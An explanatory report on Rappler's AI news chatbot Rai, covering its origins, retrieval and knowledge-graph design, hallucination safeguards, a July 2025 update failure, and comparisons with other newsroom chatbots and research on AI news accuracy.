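# Rai, Rappler's AI chatbot, and Don Kevin Hapal's case for it

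## What is Rai, and who is Don Kevin Hapal?

Rai is an AI chatbot that the Philippine news site Rappler built to answer readers' questions and released in October 2024. A reader opens a chat room in the Rappler app, types a question about the news, and gets a written answer with links to several Rappler stories. The main account from outside the company is *How Newsrooms Are Using AI Chatbots to Leverage Their Own Reporting*, published by the Global Investigative Journalism Network (GIJN), though much of its detail comes from an interview with Gemma Mendoza, Rappler's head of digital services. According to the article, Rai's answers draw on more than 400,000 published stories and on datasets that Rappler has vetted.

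Rappler tells users that they can ask about people, places, events and concepts in Philippine news. Rai also covers other countries, usually from a Philippine point of view, and takes questions in several languages, including Cebuano and Japanese. The questions appear in the chat room, and Rappler's AI research team uses them to improve the system. Access was more limited at first, when Rappler asked early testers to reply to a post and then invited them to a private room.

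Rappler is an online newsroom in Metro Manila. Maria Ressa and other journalists and entrepreneurs founded it, and the website went live in January 2012. Ressa, its chief executive, shared the 2021 Nobel Peace Prize with the Russian editor Dmitry Muratov. Philippine government agencies have brought a series of legal cases against the company since 2017. Rappler attributes the cases to its critical coverage of Rodrigo Duterte's presidency.

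Rai uses a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, which learns from a very large amount of text and writes by predicting what comes next. Because an LLM predicts likely words rather than checking facts, it can write a fluent statement, such as an exact vote total for a real senator, that is false or unsupported by its sources. This is called a hallucination. Developers try to prevent hallucinations by grounding the model, or tying its answers to a chosen set of sources. Rai's sources are Rappler's stories and data, which it searches using a knowledge graph, a database of people, places and events and the relations between them. The LLM still writes the final sentences and can get them wrong. Experts cited by GIJN expect that limiting a chatbot to a newsroom's own material will greatly reduce the risk of fabricated facts but not eliminate it.

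### Don Kevin Hapal

Don Kevin Hapal was Rappler's head of data and innovation when Rai launched, and he presented the chatbot as an example of how newsrooms can use AI to build public trust. According to Rappler's *About Don Kevin Hapal*, he started there as a digital communications specialist and then led Balikbayan, the section for overseas Filipinos. He came to data journalism while researching and writing about social media, disinformation and propaganda.

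According to 1619 Education's grantee profile *Don Kevin Hapal*, he was on the team that started Rappler's disinformation research and helped develop its digital forensics methods, which search online data for traces of organised disinformation. He wrote about state-sponsored propaganda, the harassment of journalists, and "red-tagging" (branding people or organisations as communists or terrorists). In 2021 he was a fellow in the Asian American Journalists Association's leadership programme.

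Hapal's best-known work is an investigation that Rappler credits with leading to one of Facebook's largest removals of a network. Facebook took down 73 accounts and 220 pages on its own site and 29 accounts on Instagram, which together had reached 43 million followers. The same figures, in almost the same words, accompany *Advancing dialogue with the help of AI*, an interview with Hapal published by DW Akademie, the media development arm of the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle, so it does little to corroborate Rappler's account. Neither text explains how the investigation led to Facebook's decision.

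Hapal later ran Rappler's data team, whose analysts helped Rappler and its partners plan content, marketing campaigns and ways to build an audience. He was also on the team that won the 2023 AI in Journalism Challenge, an international competition for newsrooms, with TLDR, a tool that Rappler says turns its stories into text summaries, graphics and videos. By April 2024 he also headed Rappler's "AI cluster", according to a newsletter (Rappler, 2024) about his recent talk on generative AI to more than 300 student journalists and their advisers in the Eastern Visayas. He was still writing for Rappler in 2026.

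This does not make Rai Hapal's work alone. Mendoza explained the system's design and purpose to GIJN, and the article includes only one statement from Hapal, from the launch.

### Two systems with one name

A year before readers could put questions to the chatbot Rai, Rappler gave the same name to the AI moderator of aiDialogue, a chat room for public consultation. The project grew out of a call for proposals in May 2023 from OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, for experiments in which members of the public would help decide what rules AI systems should follow. Rappler was one of the ten groups OpenAI chose. Ressa announced aiDialogue on 16 September 2023 at Rappler's Social Good Summit in Metro Manila. Rappler (2023) said that it had created the moderator in partnership with OpenAI.

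Rappler built the 2023 moderator by prompting ChatGPT to act as a focus group leader (Rappler, 2023). It invited readers to two online sessions on 17 October 2023 on how to govern AI, each planned to last about 90 minutes. Participants typed their views, and the moderator combined their answers, asked follow-up questions and produced policy ideas from them. Rappler planned to send the findings to OpenAI.

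The technique stayed in use after that project ended. Hapal told DW Akademie that local governments had used the tool to consult constituents and then drawn up local policies. He added that Rappler had also earned money from AI-powered market research.

Rai does nearly the opposite job. The 2023 moderator collected opinions that members of the public typed in, and it needed no news archive. Rai answers one reader's question with information that Rappler has already published. Its mistakes would therefore be errors about the news, rather than about what participants think. Rappler calls the chatbot "vastly different" from the earlier moderator.

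However, the dates have become confused, partly because of Rappler's own accounts. In February 2026, Rappler announced a grant for a new AI project in a story that the cryptocurrency site MEXC republished as *Rappler among 12 global publishers awarded AI innovation grant* (2026). Rappler wrote in that story that it had launched Rai in 2023 as a chatbot backed by a knowledge graph, and that Rai was "initially deployed" as a focus-group moderator. This is hard to reconcile with Rappler's October 2023 description of Rai as ChatGPT playing a role under instructions, with no knowledge graph.

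Hapal is less precise about the date. When DW Akademie asked him what was special about the chatbot, he described how it uses Rappler's reporting and then said, "We started building this in 2023." He could have meant the chatbot or the wider set of AI features in the app. Either way, he was describing when work began, which fits a release the following year. GIJN also treats the two systems as stages of one project, in which Rai began as a low-risk experiment in moderation and grew into a much more ambitious tool in October 2024.

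Rappler most likely started the work in 2023, used the name in public that September for the moderator, and released the question-answering system thirteen months later. *Newsrooms reinforce fight vs disinfo with AI tools* (Chua, 2025), a survey of Philippine newsrooms by another Manila outlet, VERA Files, supports this sequence. It lists the launch of Rai, "an in-house chatbot" offering verified information and election explainers, among the preceding year's developments.

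Dating Rai to 2023 would overstate its time in public use by a year. It would also wrongly suggest that OpenAI's programme had selected or tested Rai, when OpenAI backed the consultation experiment.

### Why Rappler wanted its own chatbot

Rai grew out of Rappler's difficulty reaching readers. Rappler had relied heavily on Facebook for traffic, which Hapal told DW Akademie had "dropped significantly over the past year". He thought that the large platforms had given up on working with newsrooms and that Rappler therefore had to bring readers onto its own platform. He also wanted a place where people could talk without harassment and journalists would manage the conversations.

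Ressa put it more starkly in an interview that GXpress' *Ressa explains app plan for a ‘shared reality’* (July 2024) reported and GIJN republished as *How Rappler Is Building Its Own Communities to Counter AI*. She said a news site has only three sources of traffic: people who come directly, search engines, and social media. Meta, Facebook's owner, had begun "choking" social media traffic, with falls that she put at 50 to 85% worldwide. She expected search traffic to fall next because Google had started placing AI-written answers in its results, and she cited an estimate of at least another 30% drop. This was a serious threat to Rappler, which then got 50 to 60% of its traffic from search. Ressa gave no source for the worldwide figures, so they are best taken as her view of the danger at the time. She concluded that digital news had no future unless newsrooms built their own technology.

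Rappler's answer was Rappler Communities, a mobile app released on 20 December 2023, ten months before Rai. The app combines Rappler's news with chat rooms on subjects from governance to K-pop, where readers can talk to one another and journalists. AI software checks messages around the clock and flags possible rule violations, and a human moderator decides what to do. The newsroom also uses the rooms for reporting. After the April 2024 talk in the Eastern Visayas, Rappler's staff searched the student journalists' messages for story leads, such as dangerous roads in Samar and killings during village elections.

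The chat rooms run on Matrix, an open protocol, which is a published set of messaging rules that any developer may use. Separate organisations can run their own servers and their users can still write to one another, much as people with different email providers can. No single company controls the whole network. Rappler chose Matrix because it lets people decide who hosts their conversations without limiting whom they can reach. Other publishers can also join, and three did in September 2025: the Philippine Press Institute, which has 65 members, and the regional newsrooms SunStar Cebu and Daily Guardian. SunStar's *Philippine news groups launch public chat rooms to strengthen local journalism* (2025) noted that Rappler's app was still the only mobile app hosting the shared platform, although readers could also reach it from a desktop computer.

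Mendoza told GIJN that a central purpose of launching Rai was to give readers an incentive to download and use the Rappler Communities app. Newsletters, the other obvious way to maintain a direct relationship with readers, are "not really a habit" in the Philippines, she said, and Rappler had ambitious targets for engagement with the app. Her reason is compatible with what Hapal says about public trust, but it is more commercial.

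Hapal's later work shows a weakness in the plan. Readers have to go to the community platform to use Rai, and most of Rappler's readers never reach it. In his 2026 article *Why readers leave (and what we're building about it)*, Hapal reports that only about 15% of sessions on Rappler involve more than one page, and that most of the audience will only ever see the article page. The article introduces the Intelligent Reader Assistant, a separate project that places background information inside the story. For example, readers of a story about Duterte's case at the International Criminal Court could learn there what the Rome Statute is, without having to think of the question and ask a chatbot.

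### Is Rai still available?

The evidence on whether Rai was still running in late 2026 is incomplete. In his 2026 article, Hapal described Rai in the present tense as a chatbot that "lets readers ask questions about our journalism", and Rappler's invitation to test it was still on the community site in April 2026. The article is the better evidence, because an old invitation can easily stay online after a service has closed.

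Rappler has since changed how it presents the app. In its November 2026 App Store listing, it calls the chat rooms Muni and describes them as a tab inside the Rappler app, still running on Matrix. It promotes the news tab, notifications and chat rooms, but does not mention Rai or any chatbot. Short marketing copy may leave out a feature, but omitting a tool built to attract people to the app would be odd. If Rai is still running, it is most likely in the Muni chat rooms. Neither Hapal's article nor the listing establishes whether readers can still ask Rai questions in the app as of December 2026.

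## How does Rai produce an answer, and what is meant to keep it accurate?

Rai first searches Rappler's archive and then has an LLM write the reply. Either stage can introduce an error, and some of Rappler's safeguards cover the search while others cover the writing.

### What Rai searches

Most of the archive is Rappler's own work. Mendoza told GIJN it holds more than 350,000 Rappler articles and ten years of in-depth and investigative stories from Newsbreak, the magazine that preceded the site. Rai can also use datasets on candidates, results and voter rolls from five national and local elections. Mendoza said Rappler was concentrating on the subjects it covers best, starting with politics.

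Rappler says in its FAQ that Rai gets the latest articles from the website every 15 minutes. The LLM doesn't need retraining each time because the system stores the articles separately and searches them when a user asks a question. Rai's access to new articles depends on these updates, which failed for several weeks in July 2025.

### The 2022 knowledge graph

One part of the system, a knowledge graph of Philippine politics, is much older than the chatbot. Rappler made it ahead of the 2022 elections using GraphDB, database software sold by Graphwise. Graphwise's *Powering Transparent Fact-Based Journalism At Scale* describes the graph in some detail, but the company wrote the piece to promote GraphDB.

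A knowledge graph stores facts as short statements that connect two things. One statement might record that a certain person ran for mayor of a certain city, and another that the city is in a certain province. Software can follow these connections to list everyone who ran for mayor in that province, even if no single record contains the list. A graph's ontology defines the kinds of things and connections it may contain. Rappler wrote its own, the Philippine Politics Ontology, to represent the country's regions, provinces, cities and municipalities and the electoral contests in them.

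According to Graphwise, Rappler used the graph to generate 46,165 candidate profiles and 1,732 location pages. The total, nearly 48,000, is slightly below the "50,000+" in the company's own summary. These figures count web pages, so they roughly indicate the graph's scope in 2022, but not how many facts it held or how many were right. Graphwise also says that data on many local candidates was sparse, so their pages may have contained very little.

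Rappler wrote the profiles by combining GPT-3 Curie, an early OpenAI language model, with its own text-generation software. Graphwise says this gave the pages some variety while reducing the risk of hallucination. Rappler was therefore already keeping its facts in a database and using an LLM for the wording two years before it released Rai.

The graph has probably grown since. Mendoza says in the Graphwise piece that the graph helps Rappler link stories and datasets, and Hapal wrote in 2026 that the newsroom had been tagging its archive so that software could query it. Neither gives the graph's current size or says how much of the archive is connected to it.

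### RAG and GraphRAG

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a way of using an LLM with more text than it can read at once. *From Local to Global* (Edge, Trinh and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual version, in which the system retrieves a small number of records relevant to the question, puts them into a prompt with the question, and has the LLM write an answer from them. To find the records, the system commonly turns texts into embeddings, lists of numbers that place passages with similar meanings close together. It then takes the passages whose embeddings are nearest to the question's.

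This works well when one or two passages contain the answer, but it can fail when the answer depends on a connection the passages leave out. Suppose a reader asks about a party's legal troubles, and the most relevant story covers a mayor's arrest without naming the party. The search may miss the story because its text isn't similar enough to the question. A knowledge graph that records the mayor's party supplies the missing connection. GraphRAG is a general name for methods that use a graph this way.

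It is also the name of a specific method that Edge and colleagues at Microsoft published in 2024. In their system, an LLM builds the graph by reading the documents in chunks, picking out people, organisations and other entities, and writing short descriptions of them and their relationships. An algorithm then sorts the graph into groups of closely connected entities, and the LLM summarises each group in advance. When a user asks a question, the LLM drafts partial answers from the summaries, scores each draft for helpfulness, and combines the useful ones.

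The Microsoft team designed GraphRAG for broad questions, such as those about the main themes of a large collection. Another LLM judged its answers more comprehensive and more varied than those of ordinary RAG. Those are measures of breadth, so they are little evidence of whether GraphRAG makes a news chatbot more accurate.

Rappler's graph came earlier, and people did much more of the work of building it. Rappler's researchers gathered and vetted the data, and in the grant announcement that MEXC republished, the company describes the ontology and graph as "curated by Rappler journalists". This changes which errors are likely. An LLM that builds a graph can misread a relationship and store the mistake. It can also list one person twice. Edge and colleagues matched names by exact spelling, so "Bongbong Marcos" and "Ferdinand Marcos Jr." would begin as separate entries. Journalists can record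 them as the same man, but they can also make mistakes, and they have less time to keep a large graph complete.

Rappler says in the FAQ that Rai reaches its graph "using the GraphRAG method". That fits the general meaning of the term but does not establish that Rappler uses Microsoft's software or system of summaries.

### One question, step by step

Hapal gives Duterte's case at the International Criminal Court (ICC) as an example of a story that needs background. A hypothetical exchange about the case shows how Rai's parts work together. A reader asks why the court still claims jurisdiction over Duterte when the Philippines has left the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the court.

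| Step | In the illustration | What Rappler has disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Interpret the question | The system identifies "the court" as the ICC and the request as one for a legal reason. | Mendoza says Rai may decline a question it cannot confidently interpret. How it interprets one is an inference. |
| Find entities and relations | It looks up Duterte, the Philippines, the ICC and the Rome Statute, and finds that the country used to be a member. | Rappler says Rai can access the graph. The form of the lookup is an inference. |
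| Fetch passages | It finds one story about the withdrawal and another about the judges' reasoning. | Rappler mentions "chunks" of text. How the system chooses them is an inference. |
| Send the passages to an LLM | The question and the two passages go to the model. The rest of the archive does not. | Rappler says it passes on only the chunks that the answer needs. |
| Write the answer | The model writes that the court claims jurisdiction over crimes allegedly committed while the Philippines was a member. | Rappler says it uses existing models to generate the language. |
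| Attach links | The two stories appear with the answer. | GIJN confirms that several linked stories appear. That they are the ones the model used is an inference. |

The second step might not work for this question. Hapal describes the 2022 graph as a map of politicians, government bodies, parties and places, so an international treaty may not be in it. In that case, an ordinary text search would have to find the right stories.

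The last inference matters most to a reader who wants to check an answer. If Rai links to the passages the LLM received, the reader can compare them with the answer. If a separate search picks stories on the same subject, they may be good further reading without supporting the answer.

### Why a correct passage can still lead to a wrong answer

*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested six chatbots over two weeks in February 2026, using 2,100 questions from same-day BBC stories. More than 70% of the errors came from failures to find the right source. When a chatbot did find it, it almost always picked the right answer. That is good news for a system like Rai, which searches one vetted archive instead of the whole web. But the questions were multiple choice and each asked for a single detail, whereas Rai has to compose an explanation.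 When the researchers removed the answer options in a smaller test, even the best systems' scores fell by 11 to 13%.

Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025) tested a task closer to Rai's in *Not Wrong, But Untrue*. They assembled 300 documents about the attempt to ban TikTok in the United States, nearly all news articles and legal papers. They asked ChatGPT, Gemini and NotebookLM five questions, from very broad to very specific, using sets of 10, 100 and 300 documents, though ChatGPT could not take the largest set. One of the researchers checked the 40 answers sentence by sentence.

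Twelve of the answers, or 30%, contained at least one hallucination. The rate was 40% for both ChatGPT and Gemini, and 13%, or two answers in 15, for NotebookLM. NotebookLM, a Google tool, is the most similar of the three to Rai because it uses RAG and cites its sources. The tools rarely invented names or numbers. More often they added unsupported remarks about a document's purpose or audience, or stated someone's opinion as fact. One answer stated a senator's opinion from a hearing as a fact about the dangers of TikTok.

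The same thing could easily happen in the Duterte example. The court's judges hold that they have jurisdiction, and Duterte's lawyers have disputed this. If Rai answered only that the court has jurisdiction, it would present one side's position as settled, even if it linked to an accurate story.

Fifteen answers are too few to estimate an error rate for NotebookLM, let alone for Rai, and the tools date from mid-2025. But newer models still have the problem. In *Precision Is Not Faithfulness*, Santillana (2026) gave several of them complete and correct data about Formula 1 races and asked them to explain teams' decisions. The data supported only 86% of the claims that GPT-5.5 made in English. Formula 1 is a very different subject from Philippine politics, but a failed search can't explain the unsupported claims, because the models were given every fact they needed.

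These errors happen because an LLM predicts each word from the prompt and from patterns it learned in training, rather than copying out the passages it receives. The learned patterns can override the prompt. *Detecting Hallucinations in Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Attention Patterns and Semantic Alignment* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2025) looked for this inside a small model, Llama 2. The researchers gave it questions about films with the relevant part of a knowledge graph, always including the facts that led to the answer. Hallucinations were more common when the model's internal representation of its answer had little similarity to those facts. The researchers think that graph data makes the problem worse, because bare statements give a model less context than ordinary prose. Llama 2 is an old model, so the study is more useful for explaining these errors than for estimating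 how often current systems make them.

An LLM could get dates wrong even when the passages it receives are accurate. For example, the Philippines gave notice of its withdrawal from the Rome Statute in March 2018, and the withdrawal took effect in March 2019. An LLM given one passage with each date could still say that the country's membership ended in 2018.

### What each safeguard can catch

Rappler's FAQ says it stopped Rai from hallucinating with "a lot of guardrails". Rappler says this means telling Rai to behave in a certain way and restricting its sources to trusted facts.

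**Restricted sources.** Restricting Rai's sources keeps out material that nobody at Rappler has checked. Mendoza complains that AI in general takes information from everywhere and treats it all alike. With the restriction, a rumour on an anonymous website should never reach Rai's LLM as evidence. But the restriction does not prevent errors that come from Rappler's own stories, including stories that were right when published but are now out of date. It also does not remove what the LLM learned from the wider internet during training.

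**Instructions.** Developers usually deal with that last problem by telling the model to use only the passages in the prompt. Rappler does not give the wording of its instructions, and an LLM can fail to follow them. Instructions meant to prevent invented answers can also lead a model to miss answers that are in the text. *Not All Needles Are Found* (2026) tested prompts that warn models against making things up. Most models became better at recognising that a text did not contain the answer, but ChatGPT-5-mini often replied "Not mentioned" when the answer was there.

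Mendoza told GIJN that Rai can reply "I don't know", often because it "was not confident it could interpret the question correctly". This should stop some bad answers to vague questions. It is less likely to help when the question looks clear and the retrieved passages look relevant but lack the one fact that matters. *SoK* (2026), a survey of RAG research, lists such passages among the reasons that hallucinations survive retrieval. Questions with a false premise are also difficult. For example, a reader might ask when the Supreme Court ordered the Philippines to leave the Rome Statute, although it never did. Suzgun and colleagues found that chatbots that scored 88 to 96% on sound questions scored only 19 to 70% on questions with a subtle error of this kind.

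Refusals also make accuracy harder to judge, since a chatbot that gives little information will make few mistakes. In Santillana's Portuguese test, the model with the best-supported claims, Grok 4.3, covered only 46% of the relevant facts.

**Source links.** A reader who opens the linked story can see whether Rai dropped a qualification or presented an opinion as fact. Of the safeguards listed here, this one is best suited to the errors that Hagar and colleagues found. But readers have to click the link and find the right passage in what may be a long article. Most visits to Rappler's website end after one page, so many readers may not do this. The links also cannot reveal mistakes in the story itself.

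Rai's answers come under the same corrections policy as Rappler's articles. Readers can report an error, and Rappler says it will look for the cause and "correct the source material if needed". This can fix a wrong date in an old story, which would otherwise keep producing wrong answers. If the story was right and the LLM misread it, Rappler would have to change the search, the instructions or the model instead. In either case, Rappler does not say in the FAQ whether it would tell the reader who had already received the wrong answer.

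**The replaceable LLM.** Rappler built Rai so that it can switch between different companies' models. This protects Rappler if a supplier raises its prices or withdraws a model, and it lets the newsroom move to a more accurate one. Models can differ considerably in accuracy. *MAM-AI* (2026), a study of a medical question-answering system for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar, gave different models the correct passages for 2,989 questions. Gemma 3n hallucinated about twice as often as the newer Gemma 4, and rewording the instructions affected the hallucination rate much less.

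But replacing a model doesn't check its answers, and it can break something that used to work. Karen De la Hoz and Pablo Manrique describe a similar failure at a Colombian news site in GIJN's *What We Learned Building a Chatbot for La Silla Vacía’s Newsroom Archive*. In 2023 one of the site's prompts stopped working from one month to the next because the model had changed without warning. For its later chatbot, the team wrote a fixed set of questions with expected answers and ran it after every change of model, prompt or setting. Rappler mentions no such test in the FAQ, though one would be useful whenever it replaces Rai's model.

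Rappler published its rules on AI in 2023, before it released Rai. The rules require a selected group of employees to test every AI tool, and senior managers to approve it, before the whole company can use it. Rappler also promises to label AI-generated content. Such testing can catch a plainly unreliable tool, and the labels warn readers to be careful.

The guidelines go further and require "thorough human review and approval" of all text that Rappler produces with AI before publication or release. It is hard to see how Rai could comply, since a chatbot that replies on demand cannot wait for an editor to read each answer, and the guidelines make no exception for live replies. Rappler may regard approving the system as approving what it writes. If so, the rule protects Rai's readers much less than it protects readers of an AI-written article, where an editor can catch individual mistakes.

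### Misuse and privacy

The app's moderation system uses AI to flag users' messages for a human moderator. It could flag someone who harasses others in the chat room, but nothing in Hapal's account to DW Akademie or Rappler's description suggests that it checks Rai's answers for factual errors.

In its FAQ, Rappler answers the question "Does Rai track my data?" with "Not at all." It then adds that users' questions "are on the chat room" and that the AI research team "uses that to improve Rai currently". Both statements can be true if "track" means following a person's activity elsewhere, but a reader could take "Not at all" to mean that nobody at Rappler uses the questions.

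Rappler also assures readers in the FAQ that only the chunks needed for the reply reach the outside model, "protecting the integrity of our data". "Our data" here means Rappler's archive. The model would normally also need the reader's question to answer it, and Rappler does not say in the FAQ what the model's provider may do with that question. Anyone with a sensitive question should assume that other people may read it.

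## How well has Rai worked, and how has it been received?

No one appears to have published an accuracy test, an error rate or a user count for Rai. Rappler gives none in its FAQ, although the questions it collects in the chat room would help it produce them. The public evidence consists of one reported fault and some general remarks, mostly from Rappler's staff.

### The July 2025 fault

Rai stopped taking in new stories for several weeks in July 2025. GIJN attributed this to a problem with the update function and reported that some answers were out of date as a result.

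This could have happened even if every story in the archive was accurate, because a news story is only accurate as of its date. For example, the House of Representatives impeached Vice President Sara Duterte in February 2025, and the Supreme Court struck the impeachment down on 25 July. Suppose Rai's newest story came from the first week of July, and a reader asked at the end of the month when the Senate would try her. Rai could have found carefully edited stories about the pending trial, summarised them faithfully and linked to them, and still given the wrong answer.

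Rai's safeguards are poorly suited to this kind of error. A clear question gives Rai no obvious reason to reply "I don't know". Restricting its sources makes things worse, since a chatbot that searches the web might have found the ruling in another newspaper. When Suzgun and colleagues switched off chatbots' web search to measure how much they depend on fresh material, scores on same-day news fell from 89–97% to 51–61%, on questions where guessing alone would score 20%. Rai still had its older stories in July, so only its answers about recent events would have been worse.

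The dates on the linked stories would have been readers' best clue to the fault. Rappler gives readers little reason to check them, because its FAQ answer to "Is Rai up to date?" begins with "Yes". GIJN does not report how Rappler found the fault or whether it warned users. If Rai had shown the date of the newest story in its archive beside each answer, readers could have seen the problem within a day or two.

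GIJN explains that newsrooms lack the large data engineering teams of commercial providers, and that failures are still common in newsroom chatbots. That is fair, but the update should run 96 times a day. If it failed for weeks, either nobody was monitoring it closely or it was difficult to repair.

### Who uses Rai

Hapal told DW Akademie that "the acceptance seems to be OK" and that it was "still early stages". He was otherwise promoting the project, so such faint praise is more believable. But he gave no figures, and "acceptance" could mean that many people used Rai or just that few complained.

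Mendoza was more enthusiastic, though she was talking about Rappler's journalists. She told GIJN that the editorial team had "been using it a lot". The faith reporter, for instance, does his own groundwork and uses Rai as a backup to help him put together background pieces from Rappler's published work. Other reporters can use it to catch up on subjects they don't follow closely. During the marathon hearings on Duterte's confidential funds, she said, a reporter might ask Rai for recent updates or to identify a newly prominent person.

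The faith reporter is the more reassuring case because he knows his subject and would probably notice a bad answer. A reporter catching up on unfamiliar hearings is much less likely to notice one. Such a reporter could miss an error like the one in GIJN's own article, which identifies the Duterte in Mendoza's remark as the former president, although the hearings were about the funds of his daughter Sara, the vice president. Human editors let that error through, and a chatbot using the article as a source could easily repeat it.

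Heavy use by staff still counts in Rai's favour, since journalists would have little reason to keep using a tool that wasted their time. But it doesn't show that readers use Rai, which was the purpose of putting it in the app.

Other journalists have written about Rai, but neither GIJN nor Chua reports putting a set of questions to it and checking the answers. GIJN named it as a leading example of a newsroom chatbot, alongside Ask FT from the *Financial Times*, *Forbes*' Adelaide and the *Washington Post*'s Ask The Post AI. It added that the newsrooms describe all of these tools as experimental and capable of error. Chua listed Rai among several Philippine experiments, including a fact-checking bot on Facebook Messenger and an AI-animated version of a long investigative report.

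### What outside experts say about newsroom chatbots

GIJN also interviewed three people from outside Rappler. Their comments concern newsroom chatbots as a type, and none of them describes testing Rai.

Latanya Sweeney, who heads the Public Interest Tech Lab at the Harvard Kennedy School, worries about what an archive leaves out. Newsrooms write about a government department when something goes wrong there. A chatbot that draws only on those stories may describe the department as little more than a series of scandals, even if each story is true. A source the chatbot cannot search may have a better answer.

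Mendoza's closest reply is that Rappler concentrates on its strongest subjects, such as politics. That helps with subjects Rappler has barely covered, but much less with Sweeney's main concern, because controversy dominates political news more than most other kinds. Rappler is also a party to some of the stories in its archive, including the government's legal cases against it, and Rai would answer questions about those from one side's coverage.

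Sweeney suggests that independent newsrooms could pool their archives. Rappler has taken a small step in that direction by bringing other Philippine publishers onto its chat network, where they share chat rooms but not archives.

Bill Grueskin, a professor at Columbia Journalism School, tried Ask FT in May 2025. The tool searches *Financial Times* stories going back to 2004 and is open only to the paper's professional subscribers. Within seconds, it gave him a "thoughtful, accurate" summary of the trade war between China and the United States, with footnotes, but it couldn't tell him how many cars Tesla sold in 2024. Rai might do better on election numbers, because it has datasets of election results and candidates, but it probably couldn't answer a question about car sales either.

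Grueskin thinks most news sites have terrible search engines, and he gets better results by searching a newspaper's site through Google. In his view, a chatbot that searches edited stories, including any later corrections, would be an improvement, provided it doesn't add invented quotes or facts. By that standard, Rai could be worth having even if its summaries were only fair, as long as it found the right stories.

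Francisca Skoknic co-founded LaBot, a Chilean chatbot that ran from 2017 to 2023. It offered readers a menu of expected questions with answers that journalists had written in advance, which prevented hallucinations but left it unable to answer unexpected questions. She thinks newsroom AI chatbots make sense because people often want a specific answer from a brand they trust and lack the time for a whole article. She named Rappler as the kind of outlet that could provide one, but she thinks the chatbot must admit when it doesn't know the answer.

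Mendoza says Rai declines to answer when it should. GIJN tested the *Washington Post*'s chatbot for this by asking who ordered the assassination of Sir Henry Wilson in London in 1922. The chatbot replied that it couldn't generate an answer, whereas ChatGPT named Michael Collins as the likely culprit, a highly disputed claim. GIJN reports no similar test of Rai, so Mendoza's word is the only evidence for her claim.

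### Other newsrooms' chatbots

VERA Files has published more about its own chatbot, SEEK, which draws on more than 5,000 of the outlet's stories and fact checks to answer questions and uses Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Sonnet to write the replies. According to JournalismAI's *Vera Files*, a profile by the programme that helped to fund SEEK, 77 people took part in a trial in September 2025 and 39 evaluations came back. The testers rated SEEK highly for understanding questions and for the quality of its answers, but the profile does not include the scores.

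VERA Files' *Meet SEEK, our AI chatbot built on 17 years of reporting* (2025) dates the trial to August and reports that 82% of those who completed the feedback form would recommend SEEK. If all 39 evaluations were completed forms, that is 32 people, or about two-fifths of the testers. About half the testers gave no evaluation, and people who lose interest in a tool often don't fill in a feedback form. The trial also measured satisfaction, and a fluent wrong answer can satisfy a reader who has no reason to doubt it.

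Still, VERA Files has given more figures than Rappler has, and it is franker about the risks. It tells readers that SEEK may hallucinate and can give different answers to the same question, and that they should always check the cited sources. It also says that it left opinion pieces, editorials and columns out of SEEK's archive. Rappler does not say in its FAQ whether Rai can draw on opinion pieces, which it might present as fact.

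VERA Files' research with potential users also complicates Skoknic's advice. JournalismAI reports that these people would not use the tool if it failed to answer their questions. A chatbot that says "I don't know" more often may therefore be more honest but less popular, which is a problem for Rappler because it built Rai partly to draw people to its app.

La Silla Vacía, the Colombian site with the fixed set of test questions, has described its method in more detail than either Philippine newsroom. In their October 2026 article for GIJN, De la Hoz and Manrique explain that they launched their chatbot, SillaIA, on 24 June 2025 in only three sections of the site: national news, live coverage and profiles of political figures. They wanted to learn how much its answers varied and which kinds of question could lead to a serious mistake. They kept the test questions in a hand-built spreadsheet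 with columns for the date and the model. A small newsroom can evidently afford such testing, so cost alone would not explain why Rappler has published nothing similar.

Some newsrooms decided not to launch chatbots. According to *The GenAI Catch-22* (2026), a study of Norwegian newsrooms, TV2, Dagbladet and VG planned in January 2025 to offer chatbots that answered readers' questions about politics before that year's parliamentary election. These might have replaced the quizzes that match voters with parties, but the newsrooms shelved the plans over the spring and summer. Readers asked more detailed questions about a domestic election, so the chatbots needed to be more accurate, and user tests found little interest in them. TV2's AI manager said that a chatbot demands more of readers than information an editor has already selected for them. Norwegian readers did use two other chatbots that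 went live, which answered around 100,000 and 70,000 questions. Rai also specialises in domestic politics, and a similar concern about readers' effort lay behind Hapal's later Intelligent Reader Assistant.

### How general AI assistants handle the news

Most readers who don't use Rai can ask ChatGPT or a similar assistant instead. *NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), the most recent large test of such assistants, put 3,135 political and current-affairs prompts to four of them and collected about 12,500 answers. Nearly half the prompts came from online political discussions, on sites such as Reddit. Experts wrote about a quarter, including some designed to trip the assistants up, and the rest were synthetic. All four assistants could search the web. The results are for the versions available on 10 May 2026.

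| Assistant | Answers with at least one false claim | Average share of an answer's claims judged false | Source quality (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.5) | 8.9% | 0.85% | 74.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.6% | 3.07% | 78.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 41.1% | 4.30% | 81.5 |
| Grok 4.3 | 42.9% | 3.62% | 73.7 |

The first column looks worse than the second because the answers were long, averaging 11 to 19 checkable claims each, and a single false claim failed the whole answer. An AI judge checked the claims, and it tended to reject ones that human experts accepted. A senior fact-checker reviewed more than 200 of these disagreements and found the judge's verdict correct or reasonable in 60% of them. The true error rates are therefore probably somewhat lower than the table suggests. The judge also ran partly on GPT-5.5, the model behind the ChatGPT answers, so it may have favoured ChatGPT.

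Claude had the best source score but the second-worst record on false claims, while ChatGPT made the fewest false claims with only middling sources. The source score reflects what kind of publication an assistant cites and whether a state controls it, not whether the publication supports the claim it is cited for. The quality of a newsroom's archive should therefore not be taken as a measure of the quality of its chatbot's answers.

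Older results were worse. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC ran a study with 22 public broadcasters. Its main finding, according to DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, was that assistants misrepresented the news in 45% of cases. EBU (2025) reported major accuracy problems in 20% of answers, including outdated information of the kind Rai gave in July 2025. The two studies counted errors differently, so the gap between them doesn't measure progress.

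AI assistants do better when they are given the right text. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers* (2026) covers 41,331 summaries of 13,777 news articles by the AI tools in three web browsers. On average, the original article contradicted only 2.5% of a summary's sentences. Rai's task is harder because it must first find the right stories and then often combine several.

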